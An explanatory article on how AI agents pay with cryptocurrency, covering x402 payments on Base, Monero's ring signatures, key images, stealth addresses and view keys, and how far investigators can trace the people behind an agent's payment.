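# Anonymous cryptocurrency payments by AI agents and the identification of the people behind them

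## How AI agents pay on public ledgers, and what attribution requires

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions without a person approving each one. Since 2025, agents have increasingly made payments. A developer puts digital money into a wallet that the agent can use, and the agent spends it on data, computing power or the services of other software. The best-documented payments run over public ledgers, where anyone can look up what a given wallet has paid and received. Some cryptocurrencies, most notably Monero, instead hide the payer, payee and amount through rules built into the network, so no company could reveal these details even under a court order.

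Neither kind of ledger contains legal names. That matters little when an agent buys a weather forecast. It matters more when an agent pays $40 to rent a server, the server becomes the source of an attack on a third party, and the victim wants to know who deployed the agent (set it running). The deployer is usually also the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, but a contractor who sets up an agent for a client is an exception. How much the victim can find out depends on the ledger, on the records kept by the companies involved, and on whether anyone linked the agent to a responsible person beforehand.

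### Ledgers, keys and stablecoins

A blockchain is a list of transactions kept by many computers, each with an identical copy, instead of by a bank. New transactions are added at the end, and if someone changes an old one in their copy, the other computers reject that copy. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the reason blockchains suit software that deals with strangers, since both sides can check a payment without trusting each other or a shared intermediary.

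Each ledger entry moves value from one address to another. An address is like an account number, except that nobody issues it. The user's software picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes the address from it. Working out the key from the address is infeasible, so the user can publish the address without revealing the key. To spend, the software signs a payment instruction with the key, and the network's computers check that the signature matches the address. They check nothing else about the payer. Whoever has the key can spend the money, whether that is the owner, an employee, a thief or a program. These ledgers are pseudonymous, meaning that an address is not a legal name but anyone can follow its activity.

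Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The dominant stablecoin for these payments is USDC, issued by Circle. USDC balances are recorded in a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger, and Circle can freeze the balance at any address. Much of the traffic runs on Base, a network operated by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), from a Bitcoin-focused outlet, objects that this leaves two trusted companies in the path of every supposedly permissionless payment. Reliance on these companies also makes it easier to trace or stop a payment.

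An agent "holds" a key only in a loose sense. In the simplest arrangement, a developer generates a key, stores it where the agent's software can use it, and sends some USDC to the matching address. Only the balance then limits what the agent can spend. Zhang and colleagues describe tighter arrangements. The owner can keep the money at another address and approve the agent to draw up to a set amount, or keep it in a smart-contract wallet that checks rules about rates, totals and permitted uses before releasing anything. There are also custodial platforms, companies that manage wallets for many customers' agents and top them up from one central treasury. A custodial platform probably knows who its customers are, but the shared treasury makes them all look alike to outside observers.

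### One x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used protocol for these payments is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's request protocol set aside decades ago and which almost nobody used. A purchase goes like this:

1. The agent's software requests something from a seller's server, for example a month's use of a rented machine.
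2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move that amount of USDC from its own address to the seller's. This happens off the ledger and costs nothing.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that processes x402 payments, checks the signature, submits the authorisation to the ledger and pays the network fee.
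6. The USDC contract moves the money and logs the authorisation as used, so that nobody can submit it again. The seller delivers.

The buyer never opens an account, and no person confirms the purchase. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, considers this the protocol's main attraction because sign-ups and approvals slow software down.

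After the payment, anyone can read the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the time, the facilitator's address and the authorisation's serial number on the ledger. The request and the reply stay off the ledger, so it doesn't show what the agent bought. It also doesn't label the transfer as an x402 payment. Ling, Zhou and colleagues measured x402 use across all of Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), and had to infer which transfers were x402 payments by checking each authorised USDC transfer against lists of known facilitators.

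The payee's address can also fail to show which agent was paid. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many payments to agents that sell services go into a shared escrow contract, which releases the money once the work is done. Of 669 customer reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment as proof of purchase, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow address. The deposit has no job number, and the address that later receives the money does not match the one the selling agent has publicly declared.

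### How many of the payers are agents

In autumn 2026, Chainalysis and its competitor TRM Labs published figures on x402 that could give readers opposite impressions.

*Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites the Chainalysis report of 14 October, which puts the total on Base at about 138.5 million payments by the end of September. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) adds that the total was about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents, an amount at which a card fee could exceed the price of the service. It also reports that wallets now start spending much sooner after their first deposit. The median wait was 73 days in late 2025, but only 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. These figures suggest that developers are giving agents a budget and the agents are spending it promptly.

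*Who's Actually Paying?*, a TRM report by Hodge (2026), starts with 198.9 million settlements worth about $52.7 million, made since May 2025 on Base, Solana and Polygon. Hodge then removes addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This removes about half the money, leaving $25.62 million that might be commerce. To estimate how much of this came from agents, Hodge applies two tests. The permissive test keeps payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also requires activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Depending on the test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money passes, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period.

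The raw counts hardly conflict. Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million settlements on Base and 49.5 million on Solana between September 2025 and June 2026, so most of the gap between Chainalysis's 138 million and TRM's 198.9 million comes from TRM counting more networks. However, Ling and colleagues' Base count had nearly reached Chainalysis's September total by late June, so either growth slowed sharply over the summer or the two used different filters. The firms mainly differ over what a payment is evidence of. Chainalysis chose x402 because its designers built it for agents, and describes the payments as agent payments. Hodge points out that the protocol doesn't require an agent, and that anyone can write a ten-line script that makes the same request and produces an identical ledger entry.

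On that point the evidence favours TRM. Ling and colleagues classed 21% of the Base settlements as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or that the money went round a closed loop, and a further 64% as transfers inside a cluster of linked wallets. Three wallets paying themselves in November 2025 account for a fifth of the entire count. In another case one operator gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each; those wallets made 31.5 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money went back to the original funder. Such traffic is cheap to produce because facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that about $356,000 in fees would reproduce all 136.7 million settlements. (They do not call all of it deception, since a custodial platform's internal bookkeeping could look much the same.)

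TRM's estimate that agents spend 0.6% to 7.5% of x402 money deserves less confidence than its finding that half the money is not commerce. The estimate depends on the assumption that an agent's payments vary in size, and Hodge concedes that this may miss agents with a single purpose. Ling and colleagues do not try to certify any payment as genuine, because an agent that pays a fixed tenth of a cent per call will produce identical, regular, tiny payments, just as a script does. Agents probably spend a small share of x402 money, but nobody can determine that share from the ledger.

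Totals from other sources vary even more depending on the definition. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports $15.0 million in "adjusted volume" over 109.6 million x402 transactions. Bitquery, a data vendor, counted every payment of the same technical form on five networks and got $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone. Nearly nine tenths of that went through one contract that moves funds between networks. Bitquery's figure for agents on Base and Polygon that month was about $57,000.

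### The two links in attribution

Attributing an AI agent's action means establishing which agent took it and which principal that agent acted for. A payment record does not fully establish either.

The link from action to agent is hard to establish because the ledger record proves only that someone or something used a particular key. Analysts with the complete ledger could not separate agents from scripts across 198.9 million payments, and a victim looking at one payment is no better placed. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of wallets connected to agent software, acknowledges, as a limit of its data, that a transaction from such a wallet does not prove that an agent initiated it. The developer might have sent it by hand, or a thief might have copied the key. Several agents can also share one wallet. Xiong and colleagues tried to match incoming payments to registered agents and found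 that a match is clean only when the payment goes directly to a wallet that exactly one agent had declared at that moment.

Investigators can look for a link between an agent and its principal in two places on the ledger, public registers and the origin of the wallet's money. The largest register, ERC-8004, had about 173,000 entries on three networks by May 2026, but the owner of an entry is listed as another address, not a person. Hodge notes that ownership claims in such registers are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants make none. Xiong and colleagues found that between 3% and 15% of entries, depending on the network, had a valid description and at least one working service. Credentials can be checked by a third party, but that requires more than a ledger. The origin of the money is the better lead. If a wallet's first deposit came from an account at an exchange, the exchange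 has usually verified the customer's identity. However, this identifies whoever funded the wallet, who may not be the principal.

Attribution is also only part of what a victim wants. Accountability is the ability to make someone answer for an action, by explanation, payment or punishment. Legal liability is narrower and means that, under the law, a particular person owes compensation or deserves a penalty. These do not always occur together. Investigators might name the deployer of the agent that rented the server but find that the deployer lives beyond the reach of any court order, which is attribution without accountability. A deployer within reach might have to explain what happened but owe nothing, if liability there requires carelessness and the deployer was careful. A deployer may also be fully liable under the law even if nobody ever finds them.

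### Why principals want privacy and victims want names

Businesses that run agents have a problem with public ledgers because suppliers and competitors can read them. An x402 seller sets its first price before it sees who is paying, but after one sale it has the buyer's address and can look up the wallet's balance and entire purchase history. Suppose an investment firm's agent buys satellite images of one mining company's sites every morning. The image seller can see whether the firm also pays rival image sellers and set its next price accordingly. A competitor who works out whose wallet it is can guess which company the firm is about to bid for. Defenders of private payments say they want the privacy that bank customers already have, since a shop that takes a card payment does not receive the customer's bank statement.

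Work by Ling and colleagues suggests that the worry is realistic. Using public data alone, they grouped thousands of wallets by operator, named several operators by matching addresses against a public catalogue of services, and in one case found that money returned to the address that sent it within 16 seconds. Giving each agent a separate wallet protects a principal less than one might expect, because a shared source of funds was one of the two signs they used to group wallets.

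Those who want attribution argue that unless somebody can find a responsible person or company, the victim pays for the damage and the next deployer has no reason to take more care. A court cannot fine a program, and the wallet that paid for the server may hold only a few dollars. Hodge makes a related complaint about financial compliance. Banks built their safeguards around a human decision, with a confirmation step or review queue where someone can stop a payment, and an x402 purchase has no such step. The payments are also so small and numerous that they fall below almost every limit on value but exceed almost every limit on frequency. TRM sells tracing services and so has an interest in making this complaint, but its description of the protocol is accurate.

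The case for privacy and the case for identification conflict less than their holders tend to assume. The investment firm wants to hide its purchases from suppliers and rivals, and a single court order revealing them after a proven harm would do it little damage. The victim doesn't need the firm's purchase history. They are opponents because a ledger like Base shows every payment to everyone, while one like Monero shows outsiders almost nothing. The disagreement is harder to resolve with those defenders of privacy who reject any arrangement that lets an official identify a payer, because they think whoever holds that power will eventually abuse it or lose control of it.

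### The rented server on a transparent ledger

Suppose the $40 went through x402 on Base, and the rented server then flooded a small online shop with traffic and kept it offline for a weekend. A payment of that size is unusually large, since the average settlement in TRM's data is about 26 cents, but payments above one dollar made up 95% of the money moving through x402 on Base in the Chainalysis figures that TFTC reported in June.

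The shop's logs contain the server's internet address, and public registers list the hosting company that controls that address. If the hosting company cooperates or a court compels it, it can look up which payment covered that server. It may have no customer file, because the sale required no account, but it has the payer's ledger address, the time of the payment, and any connection data it kept.

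The shop's investigator can then read the wallet's full transaction history on the ledger without anyone's permission. Suppose the wallet received 100 USDC from a second address two days before the attack, and paid three other sellers before it rented the server. Those sellers and the facilitator may also have logs, but the second address is the more promising lead. If it belongs to an exchange, the exchange can match the withdrawal to a customer, and the investigator can get the customer's name through a court order. If it is the treasury of a custodial platform, the ledger doesn't show which customer's agent was involved, so the investigator has to ask the platform. If it is another private wallet, the investigator looks up which address funded it, and repeats the process until the trail reaches a company that keeps records or there are no more leads.

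Even if tracing the payment produces a name, it is the name of the person who withdrew 100 USDC from an exchange, who may be the deployer or may have sold the coins to the deployer. Determining whether the agent or someone with a copy of its key rented the server requires the agent's own logs, which the deployer likely holds. The flood of traffic was a separate act from the rental, and the payment record doesn't show who directed it. The victim would need lawyers, quite possibly in several countries, to recover a weekend's lost sales.

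The ledger shows a path from one record-keeping company to the next, but not the name of the person behind the agent. The investigator can follow that path only because the payer and payee are visible at every step. If the agent had paid on a ledger that hides them, the investigator would have reached the hosting company but probably gone no further.

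## How ring signatures hide the payer

Digital money is easy to copy, so every ledger needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. On Base or Bitcoin, each payment shows which funds it uses, and the computers that keep the ledger reject a second payment from funds already spent. The same visibility let the shop's investigator trace money from the hosting company back to an exchange. Monero, which launched in 2014, was designed to reject double spends while hiding which coin each payment spends. It uses a ring signature to prove that the owner of one coin in a listed group signed the payment, without showing which coin. It also uses a tag called a key image, which exposes a second attempt to spend the same coin.

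Ring signatures are older than cryptocurrency. Mackenzie and Noether (2015), in *Improving Obfuscation in the CryptoNote Protocol*, explain them with an example from the 2001 paper that introduced them. A government employee wants to leak a document and prove that it came from inside the office. The employee signs it with their own private key and the public keys of several colleagues, who don't have to agree or even know. Anyone can verify that one of these people signed, but not which one. Unlike group signatures, an earlier technique, ring signatures have no manager whom a court could order to name the signer.

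### Spending a coin, step by step

A Monero "coin" is an entry on the ledger that contains a one-time public key and an amount in hidden form. An earlier payment created it, and only the owner's wallet can work out the private key that spends it. Coins come in any size, and a wallet always spends a coin whole and sends itself the change as a new coin. To spend one, the wallet does the following:

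1. It picks 15 other people's coins from the ledger as decoys.
2. It lists the decoys together with the real coin. These 16 coins are the ring.
3. It computes the key image from the real coin's private key.
4. It signs the payment. The signature proves that the signer knows the private key of one of the 16 coins, and that the key image comes from that same key.
5. It sends the whole package to the network, including the new coins for the payee and for change.
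6. Each computer on the network checks the signature against all 16 public keys, then looks for the key image in a list of every key image used so far. If the image is new, the computer accepts the payment and adds the image to the list. If it is already there, the computer rejects the payment.

A payment that spends several coins has a separate ring and key image for each.

A network upgrade on 13 August 2022 raised Monero's ring size from 11 to 16 (Monero, 2022). The owners of the 15 decoys don't sign or approve the payment, and they aren't notified that a stranger's wallet has listed their coins. CryptoSlate's *Monero enhances privacy, security features with new upgrade* (2022) described the change as an increase in "co-signers", which is an understandable misreading.

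Ring signatures prevent outsiders from telling which coins are still unspent, because a coin can appear in many rings before its owner spends it and in many more afterwards. Mackenzie and Noether avoid Bitcoin's standard term "unspent transaction output" for this reason.

### Why two spends of one coin collide

The key image formula comes from van Saberhagen (2013), in *CryptoNote v 2.0*, a paper by a pseudonymous author whose protocol Monero is built on:

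I = x · Hp(P)

Here x is the coin's private key and P is its public key. P equals x · G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve that everyone uses. For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a set of points that a computer can add together, and x · G means G added to itself x times. Computing P from x is quick, but working back from P to x is infeasible. Hp is a hash function that turns a public key into another point on the curve, which looks random but is always the same for the same key. I is the key image, also a point on the curve.

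The formula has no random input, and each coin has one x and one P, so each coin has exactly one key image. If the owner tries to spend the coin again with new decoys and a different payee, the signature will look different but the key image will be the same, and the network will reject the payment. The owner can't substitute a made-up image because the signature would then fail the check. Two different coins have different keys and therefore different images, and nothing in the images shows that one wallet owns both. An agent that makes five payments from five coins leaves five key images that look unrelated.

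An observer could try to find the signer by checking, for each of the 16 public keys P in the ring, whether I is the same multiple of Hp(P) as P is of G. This is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on a curve like this with an ordinary computer. Van Saberhagen proves that anyone who could pick out the signer more often than by chance could also solve that problem.

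The hash function is needed because multiplying x by a second fixed point would also give each coin a unique tag but, as van Saberhagen explains, would be unsafe. Someone who sends Bob two coins doesn't know the private key of either, but does know the difference between the two keys, because the sender's wallet helped to derive them. With a fixed point, the difference between the two key images would be that known number times the point, so the sender could check for it and learn when Bob had spent both coins. Hashing P prevents this by giving every coin its own base point.

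It remains to explain how a signature can prove knowledge of one key in 16 without showing which. In van Saberhagen's version, the signature contains two numbers for each ring member i, a challenge cᵢ and a response rᵢ. The checking computer uses them to calculate two points:

Lᵢ = rᵢ · G + cᵢ · Pᵢ

Rᵢ = rᵢ · Hp(Pᵢ) + cᵢ · I

It then hashes the payment together with all 32 points, and accepts the signature if the result equals the sum of the 16 challenges. For each of the 15 decoys, the signer can choose both numbers at random. For the real coin, the signer picks a random number q and uses q · G and q · Hp(P) as the two points. All 32 points are now fixed, which determines the hash, so the last challenge must equal the hash minus the sum of the other 15. The signer can answer it only by calculating r = q − c · x, which requires the private key. In the finished signature all 16 pairs look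 random, so nobody can tell which challenge came last.

Monero has since adopted more compact signatures, most recently CLSAG, which Monero's *Roadmap* dates to 2020. The newer signatures arrange the challenges differently, but they still leave one gap that the signer needs a private key to close.

### The odds for an observer

With no other information, an observer has a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) of guessing which ring member is the real coin. If the observer can rule out 12 decoys, four coins remain and the chance rises to 1 in 4. Learning that somebody spent a decoy elsewhere is enough to rule it out, without breaking any cryptography.

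Mackenzie and Noether show how that can happen when some people spend without decoys. Alice pays with a ring made of her own coin and coins belonging to Bob, Cynthia and Doug. The other three later spend their coins without decoys, which reveals that those coins went into other payments. Only Alice's coin is left, so everyone can see which coin she spent. Anyone who had used her coin as a decoy now loses that decoy too. *A Note on Chain Reactions in Traceability in CryptoNote 2.0* (Noether, Noether and Mackenzie, 2014) had described this four months earlier. The observer learns which one-time key matches which key image, but still has to find out who controls the key.

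Somebody who owns decoys in a ring can also rule them out. If one party owned half of all the coins from which wallets draw decoys, and wallets drew at random, a payment with two decoys would have a 1 in 4 chance of drawing both from that party's coins. With 15 decoys, the chance that all of them belong to that party is about 1 in 33,000, but the party would still own seven or eight of the decoys in a typical ring and could rule those out.

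The 1 in 16 figure also depends on the decoys being as plausible as the real coin. People tend to spend coins soon after receiving them, so if a wallet picks mostly old decoys, the newest coin in the ring is probably the real one. Mackenzie and Noether identified this problem but recommended no fix, because they had no reliable data on how long Monero users keep their coins. Researchers later measured how often such guesses succeed.

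### Hidden amounts

Visible amounts would undermine the ring. In the original CryptoNote design, the ledger showed every amount, and a wallet could only use decoys of the same amount as the real coin. Mackenzie and Noether give the example of a leftover coin worth 0.00111111 XMR (Monero's currency unit), whose owner had to spend it without decoys because no other coin had that value. Monero introduced hidden amounts in 2017 and made them compulsory the same year. Any coin with a hidden amount can now serve as a decoy for any other.

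Monero hides each amount in a commitment. To commit to an amount a, the wallet picks a random number b and publishes the point b · G + a · H, where H is a second fixed point. The random part disguises the amount, but commitments can still be added together. Suppose a wallet spends a coin of 5 XMR, pays 3, returns 1.99 to itself as change and pays a fee of 0.01. If it chooses the random numbers so that they balance too, the commitments on the two sides have equal sums exactly when the amounts do, and the network can check this without learning the amounts. Because the network doesn't know which of the 16 coins is being spent, the wallet publishes a new commitment to the same amount, and the ring signature proves that it matches the real coin. The sums would also balance if someone turned 5 XMR into coins of 105 and minus 100, so each new coin comes with a range proof, which shows that its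 amount isn't negative and reveals nothing else about it.

On a ledger like this, nobody can detect counterfeiting by adding up all the coins, so users have to trust the mathematics. Until recently, the published proofs covered only individual components, and they did not rule out concrete attacks that arose from the scheme's complexity. *A Holistic Security Analysis of Monero Transactions* (Cremers, Loss and Wagner, 2024) gave the first proof for the whole transaction scheme. It treats the hidden payments as a flow through a network and shows that no more can come out than went in. It also shows that an attacker can't steal an honest user's coins or block the user from spending them. The proof does not cover how well the scheme hides its users.

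### Why Monero doesn't let payers opt out

Payer privacy was optional at first. Van Saberhagen considered untraceability essential to electronic cash but let payers choose the number of decoys. An observer would have a 50% chance of guessing which coin was spent if the payer used one decoy, and a 1% chance if the payer used 99. The signature grows in proportion to the ring, so more privacy meant a higher fee. Payers could also use no decoys, which saved money but revealed which coin they had spent.

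This arrangement lets one person's choice weaken other people's privacy, as it did for Alice. Mackenzie and Noether therefore recommended that the network reject any payment with fewer than two decoys, except where too few matching coins existed. They also considered a milder alternative, in which the software would tag coins as safe or unsafe to use as decoys. They objected that a coin could pass this check and still be exposed by a careless payment several steps away, and that users could still opt out. They preferred privacy "as a uniform policy across the network".

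Monero's developers adopted the minimum in spring 2016. The ban on spending without decoys helped bring the traceable share down from about 95% to 20%, according to *An Unofficial Response to "An Empirical Analysis of Linkability in the Monero Blockchain"* (Ehrenhofer, 2017), a reply from the Monero community to outside researchers. The required ring grew to 5 in 2017, 11 in 2018 and 16 in 2022. *Monero will undergo a network upgrade on 16th July, 2022* (sethforprivacy, 2022) called the increase to 16 the largest absolute increase so far. The upgrade was later postponed to August. Each increase made every payment take up more data, and Mackenzie and Noether describe "heated debate" among the developers over where to stop.

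Compulsory privacy gives every payment as large an anonymity set (the group among whom the real payer is hidden) as the ring size allows. Since everyone uses a ring, using one reveals nothing about the payer. Compulsory privacy also helps make Monero's coins nearly fungible, meaning that every unit is as good as any other. On a transparent ledger, a seller may refuse a coin whose history includes a theft, or an issuer such as Circle may freeze it. Monero sellers normally can't see where a coin has been, and Monero has no issuer to freeze it.

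Monero's coins are interchangeable only within its own system. An exchange that can't tell clean coins from stolen ones can refuse them all, and many have. *Monero Weekly Roundup* (2026), from the community site Monero.how, cites TRM Labs' count of 73 exchanges that delisted Monero in 2025 over traceability and compliance. TRM also found that ledger activity stayed above its pre-2022 level, so the delistings made Monero harder to buy but didn't drive its users away.

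On other ledgers, privacy is optional. Zcash users can keep money at ordinary visible addresses or in what zkSecurity (2026), a firm that audits cryptographic systems, calls the "shielded pool", where mathematical proofs replace visible payment details. The pool's cryptography is stronger than a ring of 16, but it hides users only among others who chose to enter, and observers can see money moving in and out. Someone who deposits an unusual sum and withdraws the same sum an hour later gains very little privacy.

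Another privacy product runs on Solana, one of the networks that carry x402 payments. NewsBTC's *Helius Launches Solana Privacy Rings With Confidential Balances and Transfers* (2026) reported in November that it hides balances and amounts, but that its protection of addresses has important limits. If addresses stayed visible, rivals of the investment firm whose agent buys satellite images could still see which sellers the firm pays, though not how much.

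When privacy is optional, attribution is easier because businesses can stay visible to reassure an exchange or a regulator. Monero users can't make a payment public by choosing a weaker setting, so they have to disclose it deliberately. Outsiders can check a tracing company's conclusions against the ledger on Base, but on Monero they mostly have to rely on what the payer, the payee or an exchange is willing to hand over. No operator can make an exception for a single suspect, because each computer on the network enforces the ring size independently. Changing the rule would require the network's users to agree to install new software.

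### From 16 coins to the whole chain

Monero's developers plan to replace rings with FCMP++, short for full-chain membership proofs plus spend authorisation and linkability. Parker argues in *Full-Chain Membership Proofs Development*, a post from April 2024, that rings will always be open to statistical analysis, however carefully wallets choose decoys. Under FCMP++, a wallet would prove that the coin it spends is among all the eligible coins on the chain, instead of choosing decoys. The eligible coins are roughly all those old enough to be spent under Monero's rules.

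Listing every coin in each payment would be impossible, so the computers on the network organise the coins into a tree. They condense groups of coins into single values, then condense groups of those values, and so on until one short value, the root, stands for the whole set. The wallet proves that a path leads from its coin to the root, and disguises every step so that the proof doesn't show which path. The two additions replace the ring signature's other functions. Spend authorisation proves that the payer has the private key, and linkability provides a tag that exposes a double spend. FCMP++ hides only the payer, because amounts and payees are already protected separately.

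Parker put the new anonymity set at 100 million coins, while *Launch of the FCMP++ Alpha Stressnet* (2025) gives more than 150 million. Ruling out 12 of the 16 coins in a ring leaves four candidates, but ruling out 12 of 150 million makes no practical difference. Even an attacker who owned half of all the coins would still face 75 million candidates. There would also be no decoys whose ages could give away the real coin.

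The upgrade may also protect payers against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could derive the private key x from a public key P. It could then compute x · Hp(P) for each of the 16 members of a ring and identify the real coin as the one whose result matched the key image. This would work on old payments too, because the ledger is permanent. Parker says that the FCMP++ protocol supports protection against this attack, but that the wallet software needed to use it would come after launch. The upgrade cannot add decoys to payments already on the ledger, so a payment made today will always have a ring of 16.

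FCMP++ is not yet in use, although Monero's *FCMP++*, a short explainer for developers, calls it "the system Monero uses". *j-berman full-time development (4 months)*, a funding request from j-berman, one of its main developers, describes a plan for two "stressnets" (test networks that the developers deliberately overload), then code review and audits, an ordinary test network, and finally the main network. The first stressnet began in October 2025. The second, the beta, opened on 6 May 2026, according to U.Today's *Cardano founder praises massive Monero upgrade years in making*.

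The audits may take the longest. In *FCMP++ Integration Audit*, j-berman (2026) asked donors in April for 500 XMR (about $150,000 at the time) to have outsiders check the code in three phases. The code should be "largely ready" for the main network only after the third phase. By June, no phase was complete. On 20 October, EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* (2026) reported that the upgrade was not active and had no activation date. As of 30 November, Monero's official list of announcements contained nothing about activation.

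### The rented server, paid for in Monero

Suppose the agent that rented the server for $40 had paid in Monero. The hosting company would know how much it received and when, and it could identify the ledger entry, which contains a ring of 16 coins, a key image and some commitments. Unlike an entry on Base, this entry doesn't include a payer's address that the company could look up. If the same agent came back the next week and paid with a different coin, the key image wouldn't show that it was the same customer.

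The shop that suffered the attack can get all of this from the hosting company, but the investigator then has 16 possible coins to trace instead of a single funding address. Each coin came from an earlier payment with at least one ring of its own, so going back one more payment gives up to 256 candidates, and going back another gives up to 4,096.

An exchange might recognise one of the 16 coins as a withdrawal by a named customer, but this is a weak lead. Each coin is spent at most once and every spend uses 15 decoys, so a typical coin appears as a decoy about 15 times for each time its owner spends it. The customer is most likely a stranger whose coin the agent's wallet happened to pick. Even if the investigator ruled out 12 of the other coins, the chance that this customer's coin paid for the server would be 1 in 4. Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. To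 meet that standard from the ring alone, the investigator would have to rule out all 15 other coins, because with two coins left the chance would only be 1 in 2. In practice the investigator would look for evidence outside the ledger, such as the hosting company's connection logs or a matching time and amount in the exchange's records.

If the payment had used FCMP++, the investigator would not even have a list of 16. The exchange could still confirm that a customer withdrew some Monero shortly before the rental, but the ledger would link that customer's coin to the server no more strongly than any other eligible coin on the chain.

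## How stealth addresses hide the payee, and what a wallet owner can disclose

A ring signature hides only the payer. To hide the payee, the payer's wallet converts the payee's address into a stealth address, a new one-time address for each payment that only the payee can recognise as theirs. Monero's ledger records the stealth address instead of the payee's own address. If it recorded the hosting company's own address, anyone could count the company's sales, and a rival who rented one server would know which entries to watch. Each wallet has a separate key for recognising payments, called the view key, which the owner can give to an auditor without giving up control of the money.

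Van Saberhagen treated hiding the sender and hiding the payee as separate goals. A payment is untraceable if every possible sender is equally likely, and two payments are unlinkable if nobody can prove they went to the same person. Monero's rings are meant to make payments untraceable, and its stealth addresses are meant to make them unlinkable.

### Deriving a one-time address

A Monero wallet has two private keys, the view key v and the spend key s, both very large numbers. Their public keys are V = v · G and S = s · G, where G is the same fixed point that ring signatures use. The address that a payee gives out is V and S written together. *Zero to Monero*, a technical guide to the currency's cryptography, describes a payment in these steps:

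1. The payer's wallet picks a new random number r and computes the point R = r · G.
2. It multiplies the payee's V by r. The result, r · V, is the shared secret.
3. It computes the one-time address P = Hs(r · V) · G + S. Hs is a hash function that turns a point into a random-looking number.
4. It puts P on the ledger as the public key of the new coin, with R beside it.
5. The payee's wallet multiplies R by v. This gives the same shared secret, because v · R and r · V both equal v · r · G.
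6. The payee's wallet subtracts Hs(v · R) · G from P. If the result is S, the coin belongs to the payee.
7. To spend the coin, the payee's wallet computes its private key, x = Hs(v · R) + s.

The payee later uses the keys P and x in the ring signature and the key image. The payer knows the hash but not s, so they can't compute x and take the money back. Without x, they also can't compute the key image, so they can't be sure when the payee spends the coin.

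This example uses small numbers, though real keys have about 76 digits. The payee's keys are v = 5 and s = 7. For one payment the payer picks r = 3, so the shared secret is 15 · G. If its hash is 20, the one-time address is 20 · G + 7 · G = 27 · G, and the payee spends the coin with the private key 27. For the next payment the payer picks r = 4, so the shared secret is 20 · G. If its hash is 91, the address is 98 · G. The ledger shows the points 3 · G and 27 · G for the first payment and 4 · G and 98 · G for the second. With real keys, nobody can work out the multipliers from the points.

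An observer who suspects that both coins went to the same payee can look up that payee's V and S, but can't check without the shared secret, which takes either r or v to compute. Without the secret, P fits every payee's published address equally well, because for any S some hash value would produce P. If one payment creates two coins for the same payee, the wallet also includes each coin's position in the payment in the hash, so the coins' addresses still look unrelated.

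Earlier designs show why the payee needs two keys. *Stealth and Beyond*, by Mongardini, Friolo and Ateniese, traces the idea to a 2011 protocol in which both sides computed the coin's private key, so the payer could still spend the money after sending it. The protocol also gave the same address for every payment between the same two people. A 2013 version added a fresh random number, which made every address different. It also added the payee's public key to the address, so only the payee had the secret needed to spend the coin. However, the payee's computer needed that secret even to look for incoming payments. With a separate view key, the payee can have a computer or an outside service watch the ledger, and a thief who breaks into it can't spend anything.

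The payee's wallet has to test every new coin, because nothing on the ledger shows who owns it. Since 2022 the payer's wallet has attached a view tag, a short piece of the hashed secret, so that the payee's wallet can discard most other people's coins early. According to Monero's roadmap, this made wallets synchronise 40% faster.

Stealth addresses don't hide the payee from the payer, who needs the address to make the payment. Two customers who compare addresses will also see that they paid the same V and S. To prevent this, a wallet can generate a different "subaddress" for each customer, though in 2019 researchers found a way for an attacker to link two subaddresses of one wallet.

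### Stealth addresses on Ethereum

Stealth addresses also exist on transparent ledgers. *ERC-5564* standardizes them for Ethereum, a public ledger that runs smart contracts, and for compatible networks such as Base. The payee publishes a "stealth meta-address", which contains a public spending key and a public viewing key. *ERC-6538* describes a public register where payers can look up this meta-address. The payer's software then does essentially the same calculation as a Monero wallet, on a different elliptic curve, and sends the money to the resulting address.

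The transfer is ordinary, so the ledger shows the payer's address, the one-time address and the amount. The payer's software also calls an announcer contract, which publishes R so the payee can find the payment. The announcement includes the address that made the call, and the standard recommends adding the token and the amount. A one-byte view tag in the announcement rules out 255 of every 256 payments meant for other people, which makes the search about six times faster. The tag reveals a little of the shared secret, which lowers the security margin for privacy from 128 bits to 124 but doesn't put the money at risk.

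Suppose the hosting company had received its 40 USDC on Base at an ERC-5564 address. Its rivals could no longer look up its revenue in one place, although they might guess the payee if only one host charges exactly that price. The shop's investigator would lose very little, because the hosting company can point out the payment and the investigator can still trace the money back from the payer's address. Funding the agent's wallet through a stealth address would not hide the deployer either, because the funding transfer would still show where the money came from, so the deployer would need some other way to hide the payer.

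The payee can also lose privacy. A new one-time address holds no ETH, the currency in which Ethereum users pay network fees. If the owner tops it up from a known wallet, the ledger links the two. Ethereum's standard suggests that the payer include a little ETH to avoid this. Ethereum's tutorial *Using Stealth Addresses* says that the cryptography is sound as far as its writers know, but that side-channel attacks remain possible.

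### What a Monero view key shows

Anyone who has a wallet's view key and address can test every coin on the ledger, pick out the ones that belong to the wallet, and decrypt their amounts. *Zero to Monero* suggests that a custodian, an auditor or a tax authority could hold the key. The holder sees how much came in and when, but not who paid it, because the rings still hide the payers.

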